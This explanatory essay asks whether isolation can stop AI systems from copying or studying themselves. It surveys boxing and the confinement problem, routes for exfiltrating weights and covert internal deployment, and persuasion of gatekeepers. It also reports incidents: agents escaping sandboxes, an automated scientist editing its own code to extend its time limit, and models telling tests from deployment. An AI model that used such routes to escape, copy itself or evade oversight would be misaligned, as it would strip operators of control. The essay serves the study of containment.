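# Can isolation alone stop an AI from studying or copying itself?

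## What isolation, self-study and self-replication mean for an AI system

AI boxing, or AI containment, is the practice of running an artificial intelligence (AI) system where it can affect the world only through a narrow channel to its human operators. According to the entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, the hope is that even an AI with bad goals would be harmless as long as it stayed contained. The gatekeeper is the person who talks to the boxed AI and could let it out. Computer scientists have studied a related problem in ordinary programs since 1973, when Butler Lampson named it the confinement problem.

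A box might prevent an AI from replicating or studying itself. Self-replication means an AI setting up a working copy of itself. Air, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that an AI with copies elsewhere would survive the shutdown of the original, so operators would have to disable every copy. Self-study means an AI learning about its own design, internal states or behaviour. An AI that understood its own design might find ways to improve it or to get round its operators' controls.

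Isolation means limiting what can pass between an AI system and everything outside it. Physical isolation, or an air gap, means running the system on hardware with no outside network connection. Informational isolation means limiting what the AI can learn, from its training data or while it runs, and what it can send out. A system can have one without the other. For example, a model on an air-gapped computer may have been trained on a large part of the public web.

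### The parts of an AI system and where they sit

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in files. Training sets the weights, and they are the main thing a copy must contain. The latest round of risk tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used models with between 27 billion and 1,000 billion weights.

A model's files of numbers do nothing until a computer with specialised processors, called an inference server, loads them and uses them to work out what text should follow the text it receives. The server outputs only text, so for the model to edit a file or search the web, ordinary software has to detect a request for action in that text, pass it to a tool and return the result. This software is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Actions such as running a program the model has written usually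 take place in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud.

Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* describes how a task moves through three machines. A user gives the task to the scaffold server, which adds any background the model needs and sends everything to the inference server. The inference server returns text. If that text contains, for example, a command to run code, the scaffold server passes the command to the execution server and adds the output to the record of the task. It then sends the longer record to the inference server, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished or can get no further. Redwood Research expects even companies that take little care over security to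 use separate machines, because this is standard practice.

The phrase "the machine the AI is running on" is ambiguous. In the essay's example, an agent on somebody's laptop uses Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The agent's commands run on the laptop, but the weights are in Anthropic's data centre. If the agent took over the laptop completely, it would be no closer to its own weights than any outside hacker is. Some agents are split between two organisations by design. OpenAI's *Architecture*, a page of developer documentation, describes a setup in which OpenAI runs the harness while the commands may run on the customer's own computer.

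Escaping a sandbox is therefore different from self-replication. An agent that escapes gains access to whatever is outside, such as the internet or the operator's internal network, but its weights stay where they were unless it also reaches and moves them. Air and colleagues note that when Anthropic's model Mythos escaped a sandbox, the incident involved no weight transfer or replication. An agent can also copy itself without escaping. Redwood Research thinks some research will probably require putting model weights on the execution server, and an agent with its own weights and enough processors in its sandbox could start a second copy there.

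### Three layouts

Most commercial systems follow the hosted layout, in which a company keeps the weights on its inference servers and the agent acts through a sandbox somewhere else. The sandbox contains only the agent's actions, so preventing exfiltration, the removal of data from a protected system without permission, depends on the ordinary data-centre security around the weights. Redwood Research considers this fairly easy in the basic case, because an inference server doesn't need to open outgoing connections and an agent's workspace doesn't need enough bandwidth to transfer files as large as the weights. It is less confident about companies where AI agents do most of the work, including work on the code and infrastructure that the data centre depends on.

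A developer could instead put the weights, inference server, harness and sandbox together in one sealed facility. This setup is closest to the traditional picture of a box, and it is where physical isolation helps most. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) drew up requirements for containers in which to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability or better across the board. They judged an air gap helpful but insufficient. It reduces the number of channels in and out, but it does not protect the test data or hardware from tampering. It is also harder to maintain than it sounds, because developers may add connections to get around a technical problem, and because covert channels may remain, which are routes that leak information although nobody built them to carry messages. Sealing everything in one facility also puts all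 the components needed for a copy inside with the AI.

In the third layout, the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such a release as spreading internationally and irreversibly, with safeguards that users can remove relatively easily. Someone who runs an open-weight model can still isolate their own instance, which may protect the surrounding network from it, but this cannot contain the weights because they are already public.

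Air and colleagues worked with open-weight models from the Qwen family. Unlike in the hosted layout, the agent's commands ran on the same machine that held the model's files. When they ran the same test on Claude and GPT models, which outsiders can reach only through the companies' servers, those models could not transfer their own weights, so the researchers gave them a Qwen model's files to copy instead. A Claude agent that installs a working Qwen model has shown that it can carry out the steps of replication, but it has not replicated itself.

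### What a working copy needs

Air and colleagues divide a copy into prompts (the instructions the model works under), weights and harness. Liu and colleagues list the weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software the code needs to run. The two lists are much the same if the prompts and supporting software count as part of the harness. Besides weights and a harness, a copy needs computing power to run on and a route by which its files can get there.

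Larger models need a lot of computing power. Air and colleagues ran a model of 27 billion weights on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and one of 122 billion on two. A model of 1,000 billion weights, stored at one byte per weight, would need thirteen such processors just to hold it, and few computers outside data centres have that much memory.

Self-replication also needs a test for whether a copy works. Air and colleagues counted a copy as successful once it answered requests. For chains of copies, they set a stricter standard, requiring each new copy to launch an agent that went on to the next machine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term autonomous replication for a larger set of abilities, including earning money to pay for computing, maintaining the copies and adapting to countermeasures. These abilities affect whether a population of copies could last,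 but a copy that runs for an hour on somebody else's processors needs hardly any of them. A barrier against replication would have to prevent that copy too.

Of the four needs, the route is the one isolation affects most directly. Without a network connection, the files have no ordinary way out. Inside the enclosure, however, a few metres of cable may connect them to suitable processors. Redwood Research uses the phrase "rogue internal deployment" for an unauthorised agent that runs on the company's own machines without the intended safety measures. Such an agent might use the company's existing inference server, so there would be a second agent but still only one set of weights. Whether this counts as a copy depends partly on the definition, but the distinction matters little to an operator who has lost track of the agent.

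Researchers are concerned about this kind of internal copying. Ajeya Cotra (2026) was one of the outside investigators of that year's incident at OpenAI. In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, which gives her personal view, she expected that within six months leading agents would be able to maintain a covert deployment inside an AI company. Liu and colleagues' definition of replication refers to "other machines or clusters", but in their tests the agent starts new instances of its service within the cluster where it already runs. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can copy itself inside an enclosure, but little evidence that it can get out of one.

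A copy of an AI might not be the same agent as the original. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that an agent with a coherent set of goals may include shared memory or context as well as its weights. On that view, it is unclear whether any agent has "escaped" when stolen weights run on a stranger's server. For containment, it is enough to judge copies by what they can do. In the replication chains that Air and colleagues started, the copies mostly kept the original's abilities, and an operator would want to prevent that whether or not the copies were the same agent.

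### Grades of self-study

Copying takes no self-knowledge. An agent can move a file of weights from one disk to another with no idea what the numbers do, as a clerk can photocopy a page in a language they do not read. In the other direction, an AI might learn a great deal about itself and have no means of sending a single byte anywhere. Self-study also covers activities that differ widely in what they require:

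- general knowledge of systems of the same type
- knowledge of one's own behaviour
- reading one's own code or weights
- experimenting on oneself
- changing oneself

A model's general knowledge comes mostly from its training text. Research papers explain how language models work, and companies publish the layout of their agent systems. The pages by OpenAI and Redwood Research described above are public, so recent web text used to train a model may well include them or similar pages.

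An AI system's knowledge of its own behaviour includes what it tends to do, what it does badly, and whether its current task is a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. Strictly speaking, this is knowledge of the model's situation, not its design, but it matters for containment because a model that behaves differently under test can mislead the people deciding how much isolation it needs.

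Whether an AI system can read its own code or weights depends partly on where they are stored. A hosted agent ordinarily cannot open its weights, but it may be able to see its harness if the harness shares a machine with the sandbox. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic's engineers first put the harness, sandbox and session log in one container, a walled-off software environment, and later moved the harness out, partly for reliability and partly for security. An agent that runs on open weights may have access to the files, but opening a file of several billion unlabelled numbers is a long way from understanding it. Designers can also block access to particular parts of a system. Babcock and colleagues would let an AGI be "self-reflective" in general but deny it a detailed view of its tripwires, the automatic checks that shut it down if it misbehaves.

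To experiment on itself, an AI has to run itself, or a copy, on inputs it chooses and observe the results. One design in the Redwood Research essay lets the agent's workspace query the inference server, because research on language models requires it. An agent with this access could study a model like itself without reading any weights.

An AI system can change itself by changing its weights, its harness or just its instructions. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its automated scientist had edited its own code to give itself a longer time limit. Redwood Research observes that the system could reach this code because it ran its experiments on the same machine as its scaffold. Liu and colleagues studied a milder form of self-change by letting agents that keep their core instructions in an editable text file take part in Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents. Agents running on the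 model MiniMax-M2.1 substantially rewrote their files in response to what they read there, while agents on weaker models did not change theirs. The researchers then gave one of the rewritten files to another model, Qwen3-32B, and tried 30 attacks that hide instructions in web pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, although the model's weights had not changed. In this case the rewriting was an improvement, perhaps because the forum contained an unusual amount of discussion about security.

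### What "alone" asks of a barrier

Isolation alone prevents something only if the barrier holds whatever the AI's goals and abilities, without help from monitoring, training that makes the AI unwilling to try, or limits on its skill. Babcock and colleagues set a similar standard when they wrote that a container should remain secure even if the AGI inside turned out significantly more intelligent than its developers had anticipated. Their own design isolates the AI by blocking unintended channels and stopping parallel experiments from communicating, but it also monitors the AI with tripwires and intrusion detection.

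The hosted layout also combines isolation with monitoring. Redwood Research points to the scaffold server as the natural place for a second, trusted model to vet each command before it runs. If that model catches an escape attempt, isolation alone did not contain the AI. The same is true if the AI never tried to escape, or tried but lacked the skill, so a record without escapes is weak evidence that the isolation is strong.

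In practice, developers combine methods. After its agents got out of their sandboxes and onto the internet in July 2026, OpenAI announced tighter network isolation, more monitoring and more work on the models' training. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that focusing only on securing the test environment is a "losing battle". The strict sense of "alone" is still useful because it separates what isolation contributes from what everything else contributes. Using that sense, the question of whether isolation is enough divides into four questions.

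| Question | What the AI would achieve | What isolation would have to block |
|---|---|---|
| Copying outward | A working copy on machines outside the enclosure | Every usable route out for the weights, or for access to outside machines if the weights are already public |
| Copying inside the enclosure | An unauthorised copy on the operator's own machines | The agent's access to weights, inference servers or spare processors within the walls |
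| Study using outside information | Knowledge of its own design from papers, manuals and other people's findings | The flow of such material to the AI, in training and afterwards |
| Study using only what the AI already has | Knowledge of itself from its own outputs, reasoning and any files within reach | The agent's access to its own files and to ways of running tests on itself, and possibly its reasoning |

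Text in a model's training data counts here as outside information, because a developer could have left it out. A model isolated after training still has that knowledge, so the answer to the third question depends on when the isolation began.

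## Arguments for and against keeping an AI in a box

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs a program that somebody else wrote and owns. The program needs the customer's confidential data to do its work, and the customer wants to be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. Access controls can keep the program away from other files, but they can't stop it from passing on data the customer has deliberately given it. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence.

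Lampson's first remedy was total isolation. The program must keep no memory from one run to the next and must not call any other program, where a call is any transfer of control that the program causes. He considered this rule sufficient but "quite impractical". Almost every program relies on the supervisor, the part of the operating system that allocates storage and processor time, and a totally isolated program could not call the supervisor. The rule has to be this strict because when two programs share something, one may be able to alter it and the other to observe the change. A program can therefore leak information through the machine it runs on, even if nobody gave it a way to send messages.

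Lampson then proposed rules that a real system might be able to follow. A confined program may call other programs if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The customer decides what the program puts into any channel that outsiders can read, including channels not meant to carry information. For example, the owner has to see the bill for the program's services, so Lampson suggested that the customer calculate it from published prices, as companies do with purchase orders. The supervisor then holds the program to the customer's specifications, slowing it down if necessary. Lampson argued that a trustworthy supervisor was possible, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where full enforcement was too demanding, he suggested limiting how much could leak.

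Lampson wanted to stop a program from sending information to anyone "except its caller", because the caller was the customer he was trying to protect. When the program is a boxed AI, the caller is the operator who reads its answers. Those answers may do harm, and Lampson's rules don't block them. The rules also cover only what leaves the program, so a program that obeyed total isolation could still spend its whole run examining its own code.

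### From programs to superintelligence

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that rules or physical confinement would let people safely examine and use the results of machines far more intelligent than themselves. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get a year of thinking time for every half-minute that passes for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of thinking time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring freedom.

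Vernor Vinge compares a boxed AI to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. The comparison shows how much planning could go into each answer, but it assumes that the prisoner knows enough to plan with. A person locked in a house already understands houses and their owners, while an isolated AI might not have the equivalent knowledge. New evidence would also arrive very slowly, since a reply that took a master one minute would feel to the prisoner like a wait of almost two years.

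In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal he called the leakproof singularity, in which people create AI inside a simulated world, let nothing out, and watch to see whether the AI is safe to release. He concluded that this was impossible or at least pointless, because anyone who observes the simulation has already let some information out. The AI might also influence its observers without speaking to them. If it had access to human texts, it could work out their psychology and behave in whatever way would lead them to release it. Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well. Operators would not talk to the AI or give it information about people, and they would keep quirks in the simulated world's design to a minimum, because that world would itself contain clues about its makers. A language model trained on a large part of the web fails this condition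 because its training data already includes a great deal of information about people.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to formalise Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol for safer confinement. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay for general readers, he traces the problem to Lampson and lists Lampson's rules as the starting point for confining an AI. He thinks long-term, secure confinement is unlikely to be possible, but hopes his protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

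*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, focuses on oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, distinguishes capability control, such as boxing, which restricts what an AI can do, learn or output, from motivational control, which shapes what it wants. It argues that most of the room for improvement is in motivational control, because people probably already have a good idea of how to restrict a machine. Similarly, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides boxing into physical and informational containment and treats both as temporary aids until people can build systems with safe goals.

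### The usefulness dilemma

The main argument in these works has four steps:

1. A box is useful only if information comes out of it.
2. Any information that comes out affects people or machines outside.
3. A capable enough AI can predict those effects and choose its outputs to bring about the ones it wants.
4. If release would serve the AI's goals, it will choose outputs that lead to its release.

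So no box can be both useful and secure against a capable enough AI with a reason to leave. Operators have to accept the risk of escape unless they cut off the AI's output, which would also remove its benefit. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of what computers can calculate.

A box must emit information to be useful, since even someone who only wants to study the AI inside has to observe it. But some uses need far more output than others. To find out whether an AI can solve a problem with a known answer, an operator needs only one bit, a yes or a no. An AI that maintains a company's software needs constant access to the company's systems. An argument that treats these two boxes alike because both emit information is therefore little help in judging how dangerous either one is.

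It is also true that every output affects somebody, but some outputs affect people much more than others. In slides on AGI containment, Babcock suggests that outputs are safer when the AI controls them less directly, or when the AI has optimised them for a known goal other than persuasion. Publishing an output is riskier than showing it to the developers. If an AI writes a mathematical proof and a simple program checks it, the operators can learn that the theorem is true without reading anything the AI wrote. The dilemma applies only if at least one of the outputs available to the AI would lead to its release. If an operator has decided in advance what to do after a "yes" and after a "no", and neither action loosens the box, the answer may matter a great deal without helping the AI to get out. Operators cannot plan for every possible reply in this way when the AI writes free text.

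Most of the disagreement is about what a "capable enough" AI could do. The third step is true by definition if the phrase means "capable of finding a way out", and an operator then learns nothing from it about any actual system. If the phrase means "far more intelligent than people", the step is a prediction that could be wrong. Even a perfect player cannot beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, because no move forces a win. Similarly, an AI might have no way out through a narrow enough channel with a careful enough reader.

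*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives reasons to doubt that ordinary conversation with a boxed AI is safe. Most people who imagine themselves as the AI can think of three or four plausible ways out, and a superintelligent oracle should think of those and better ones. Even a well-meaning gatekeeper could be persuaded to release it, since it could offer a world without poverty or disease. The oracle might not even need to deceive anyone, because if its answers became essential to the economy, it would be very hard to switch off regardless of what it did afterwards.

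The fourth step concerns the AI's goals, and it doesn't follow from claims about intelligence or boxes. Many goals are easier to achieve with more resources and freedom, so a designer can reasonably expect the AI to have a reason to leave. But the designer may also be able to remove that reason, and one of the replies to the dilemma relies on this possibility.

### What the dilemma means for copying and self-study

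The dilemma is about effects outside the box, so it applies most directly to an AI copying itself out. An operator might be able to prevent this kind of copying by making the output channel very small. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits. A fairly small model, with 27 billion weights stored at one byte each, takes up 216 billion bits. Sending it through that channel would take about 136 billion answers, or some 4,300 years at one answer per second.

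However, the weights don't have to go through the channel. A few words sent through it can be enough to persuade an operator to copy the files to a disk or plug in a cable. Copying inside the enclosure may take even less persuasion, because someone only has to grant the AI some spare processors or access to an inference server for what sounds like a good reason, rather than agree to release it.

An AI can study itself without producing any output, so even a box that let nothing out would not prevent this. What it learned would have no effect on the outside world while the box stayed sealed, which may be why most of this literature is about escape.

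An AI's inputs matter more than its outputs for self-study. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers limiting input less useful than limiting output, because an oracle could deduce a great deal from any question and its operators could not tell how much they were revealing. For example, a series of questions about one type of processor might suggest to the AI what it runs on. Operators have to describe their problems to get useful answers, but those descriptions may contain information about the AI's situation.

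Chalmers also considered isolating an AI from its own machinery. In one of his designs, separate processes run the simulated world and the minds of the agents in it. Agents who examined their simulated bodies would find no brain, and he thought they would probably conclude that their minds were not physical. This would make it harder for them to inspect or improve themselves. A hosted agent, whose weights sit outside its sandbox, is in a somewhat similar position.

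The separation is incomplete because the agents could build computers inside the simulated world and develop new AIs on them. Chalmers accepted this, and imagined people watching as generations of AIs created better ones within the simulation. The host computer's speed and capacity would limit how far they could go. Even if the simulation were leakproof and no AI could copy itself out, something close to replication could still happen inside it.

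### What a leaky box can still do

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls it too extreme to say that boxing a superintelligent oracle is wasted effort because it would eventually get out. Good physical barriers would leave persuasion as the oracle's only way out. Without them it would have many others, particularly if it had access to a factory. Simple barriers may work better than clever ones, because an AI might hack a sophisticated electronic lock but "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs".

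The paper also argues that a safe oracle is much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to act on their own values. They could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This helps whoever writes the specification, but the groups would still disagree about which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

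Another reply is that a box gives people time. Yampolskiy claims only this for his protocol, and Chalmers thought it reasonable to expect an initial period in which people could observe early AIs without giving them control. Operators could also slow the simulation down, which would remove the speed advantage in Vinge's story. The delay is useful if people spend it learning to give AIs safe goals, even if the box eventually fails. But if they take a quiet year as proof that the AI is harmless, they may end up trusting it more than they would have without the box.

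Operators can also restrict the AI's output. The strictest policy in Babcock's slides, credited there to Yampolskiy, is to ask the AI only a few multiple-choice questions, so that its answers have no room for messages or tricks. Even small relaxations of this policy let the AI send much more information. Allowing the oracle to give a probability to three significant figures raises the limit from 1.6 bits per answer to about ten. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting the oracle after each run, which prevents some long-term plans from developing. This is much the same as Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory.

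With so little output, an AI would find it very hard to build a relationship with its gatekeeper or make a complicated case for release. Its answers could still do harm, since a one-word reply could falsely assure people that a new technology is safe. The paper suggests asking questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then checking a random sample of the answers. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers were all correct, the operators could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in 1,000 of the oracle's answers were wrong. That is reassuring if mistakes happen by accident, but less so if the oracle is waiting for one important question. If it gave a single harmful answer among 10,000 and the operators checked 1,000 of them, they would have a one in ten chance of checking the harmful one. The method also rules out questions too hard for people to answer, which are a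 large part of the reason for building a superintelligent oracle.

The paper also suggests putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would work only if they all happened to tell the same one. Isolating the oracles from each other therefore gives some protection that isolating them from people cannot, provided they differ enough that they would not arrive at the same lie independently.

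Defenders of boxing also point out that people routinely restrain intelligent agents. Prisoners often outnumber their guards, and some are cleverer, yet few escape. But prison designers have had centuries of escapes to learn from, and their bodies and minds work like those of the prisoners. The designers of the first box for a new kind of AI would have neither advantage.

Boxes can more plausibly hold AIs that are weaker than people at the skills needed to escape. The operators then need to know when an AI is no longer weak in this sense. One test is to leave something valuable where the AI has been told not to go. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers such traps important during an oracle's early development but nearly useless once it is superintelligent, because it would then recognise them. Testing can itself be dangerous, which is why Babcock and colleagues wanted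 a secure container for the tests. An AI also does not have to be superintelligent to escape a poorly built enclosure, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

### A box with nothing to gain outside

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter tried to design an AI that would gain nothing by influencing the outside world, so it would have no reason to use whatever influence it had. They called it a boxed myopic artificial intelligence, where "myopic" means that the agent optimizes only for the near future.

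A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer that runs the agent. The agent runs in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. At each step the agent sends the operator a message, and the operator replies and gives it a numerical reward. The agent chooses its messages to maximise the total reward in the current episode and gives no weight to later ones. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button that opens the door and ends the episode.

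Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to go outside and set up a copy of it on another computer. The operator would have to open the door first, and by then the episode would be over. Nothing the copy did could add to the reward that the agent was trying to maximise, and neither could money, allies or any other advantage in the outside world. The agent might be able to talk its way out, but it would have no reason to do so.

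The agent has to learn how its rewards come about, and it might form a mistaken model in which they depend on events outside the room after the operator leaves. Such a model could correctly predict every reward the agent has received and still give it a reason to seek power outside. Cohen and his colleagues dealt with this by making the agent favour models that need less computer memory. They assumed that a mistaken model that predicted rewards accurately would need more memory than a correct one, because it would also have to represent part of the outside world. They proved that, under this assumption, a designer can bring the probability of the agent settling on a harmless model as close to 1 as desired by making the preference for small models strong enough. The result applies in the long run and does not guarantee good behaviour early on.

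The design has other limits. The agent still has a reason to manipulate the operator inside the room if that would earn it more reward. Its answers could also cause unplanned harm outside the room. The algorithm defined in the paper would take far too much computation to run, so the result shows that such a design is possible in principle, but engineers would have to find a practical approximation.

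The design is intended to resolve the dilemma by making the fourth step false, so that release would not serve the AI's goals. Isolation is essential because, without the sealed room, outside events could affect the reward before the episode ended. But isolation isn't enough, since an agent with long-term goals in the same room would have a strong reason to persuade the operator to carry something out of it. The design also removes only the incentive to affect the outside world. The agent would still have a reason to copy itself onto spare processors inside the room, or to study its own design, if doing so would help it earn more reward before the door opened.

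### The gatekeeper role-plays

The dilemma assumes that an AI could talk a determined person into letting it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, tried to test this with a game. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let it out. Yudkowsky was answering people who planned to keep an AI boxed until it had convinced them it was friendly, and who could not imagine words that would change their minds against their will. He wrote that the point of the game was "to show that they are wrong".

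Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two AI-box games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July 2002. He agreed to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in, but both let him out. The players agreed in advance only on a minimum time and secrecy, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules after the second game.

Under these rules, the person playing the AI may not offer the person playing the gatekeeper anything real, such as money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count as a release. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Some rules favour the AI. It decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on it, so a gatekeeper who asks for a cure for cancer has to accept that the cure works. The gatekeeper also may not consult real friends about the decision.

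Yudkowsky later played three more games. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives his overall record as three releases in five attempts, so he must have won one of these three. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* entry describes a series of 26 games by Justin Corwin, who also got out in many but not all of them. Corwin set no time limit and approached his own subjects, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him. The text of Yudkowsky's games remains secret, but the forum's list includes a full log of one game between players called MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

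The games disprove the claim that no gatekeeper who had resolved to refuse could ever give in to text alone, since one genuine release is enough and there have been several. They are much weaker evidence about how often it would happen. Even if the players had been a random sample, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample was not random, because Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Such people may be unusually stubborn, or unusually willing to take an imaginary AI seriously.

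Secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. Yudkowsky said he kept the conversations private because readers would otherwise say they would not have been convinced. He has a point, since people are poor judges of what would persuade them. But without the transcripts, nobody else can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would also persuade a real guard or one that makes sense only in a game. *Shut up and do the impossible*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, quotes readers who found the results baffling. One said anybody could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. The rules require more attention than that, but they allow a gatekeeper to answer every argument with "No". Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

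The game also differs from a real box in ways that could make a real gatekeeper either more or less likely to give in. In the game, a gatekeeper who gives in loses some money and perhaps some pride. The stake was only $10 or $20 in Yudkowsky's first two games, though people offered thousands of dollars for the later three. A real gatekeeper might believe that many lives were at risk. But a real gatekeeper might also have to hold out for years against something more persuasive than a person and free to use real bribes and tricks. It is impossible to tell from the games alone which difference matters more.

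Critics also object that real barriers need not be human. A concrete wall can't be persuaded, and other programs could guard an AI without weighing its arguments. This is a good objection to using the games as evidence that all boxes fail, because the games test only a single person with complete authority to open the box, and designers can avoid relying on such a person. A useful box still needs people to read the AI's answers and act on them, but designers can make sure that no single reader is able to release the AI. Yudkowsky suggested future games in which the AI would have to convince a committee or a majority of its members, or in which the gatekeepers could legitimately free it only by acting together. He did not have time to run them himself, and said that anyone who wanted to try should set aside a lot more than two hours.

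## What mathematics proves about containment and self-reference

It is hard to settle by argument what confinement a superintelligence could talk its way out of, so some researchers have looked for a proof in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a computer program can solve. One of its theorems limits what anyone can predict about programs in general. Another shows that a program can work out its own code without outside help.

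### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a method that can determine in finite time, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. He reasoned about what are now called Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a fixed list of simple rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A Turing machine can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can, so the result covers ordinary programs too.

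Suppose a checker could always predict correctly whether a program halts or runs forever. A programmer could then write a program that feeds its own text to the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It loops forever if the prediction is "halts" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program. Sipser, in *Recursion Theorem and Logic*, a lecture at MIT, compares the checker to somebody with a crystal ball who predicts that a listener will say hello in five minutes. The listener can make the prediction false by keeping quiet.

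Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program answers every case correctly in finite time. A single case is never undecidable in this sense. For one program and one input, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is in knowing which.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost any question about what programs do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no program can answer such a question for all programs if the question concerns their behaviour, not the wording of their code, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One of their examples is whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set.

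### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues, applies this reasoning to AI. It generously assumes that someone has written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. Containment then consists of two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if not. Control(R, D) calls Harm, disables R if the result is TRUE, and lets it run otherwise.

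The proof shows that nobody can write Harm:

1. Take any Turing machine T and any input I.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if that ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine only writes on its tape. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.
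5. This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine and may receive any input from the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

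The same proof works for actions other than harm. If the last action in HaltHarm is to send out a copy of some weights, the proof shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever replicate itself. If the last action is instead to open the program's own files, the proof shows the same for one kind of self-study.

A superintelligence might check another AI much faster than a person could, but it still could not check every program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligent machines are physical devices and that, as far as present physics shows, no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

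### A checker is not a wall

The paper's theorem is narrower than its title, which suggests that no enclosure could hold a superintelligence. The paper counts a machine as containable if a control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". Such a strategy has to sort harmful runs from harmless ones. A sealed room holds back every program alike, so nobody has to predict what any of them will do. In *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, co-author Iyad Rahwan calls the containment *algorithm* unusable. That description is fair, and the result gives no reason to doubt that a sealed room could contain a superintelligence.

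The paper considers complete isolation in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Its objection is that people would lose the AI's enormous potential benefits, which is the usefulness dilemma again rather than a result about computability.

The proof relies on isolation. Step 3 works only because "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". If T could hurt people while it ran, HaltHarm might do harm without T ever halting, and Harm's answer would no longer show whether T halts. According to the paper, Harm would also have to simulate R "in an isolated situation", which is a kind of box, because the check itself must not hurt anyone. (The proof does not need this claim, because it rules out every method, including ones that analyse code without running it.) But none of this shows that real boxes work, because a Turing machine is isolated by definition, while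 a real computer has a power cable, gives off heat and needs staff.

Fox thinks a definition of containment should cover leaks from the machine's workings as well as its answers. He describes two programs that differ only in that the first starts by writing a secret on its tape and erasing it. Both always give the same answers, but anyone who can watch the tape learns the secret, so only the second program is contained. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that programs with the same outputs always share, so Fox concludes that the theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable, and that the question remains open.

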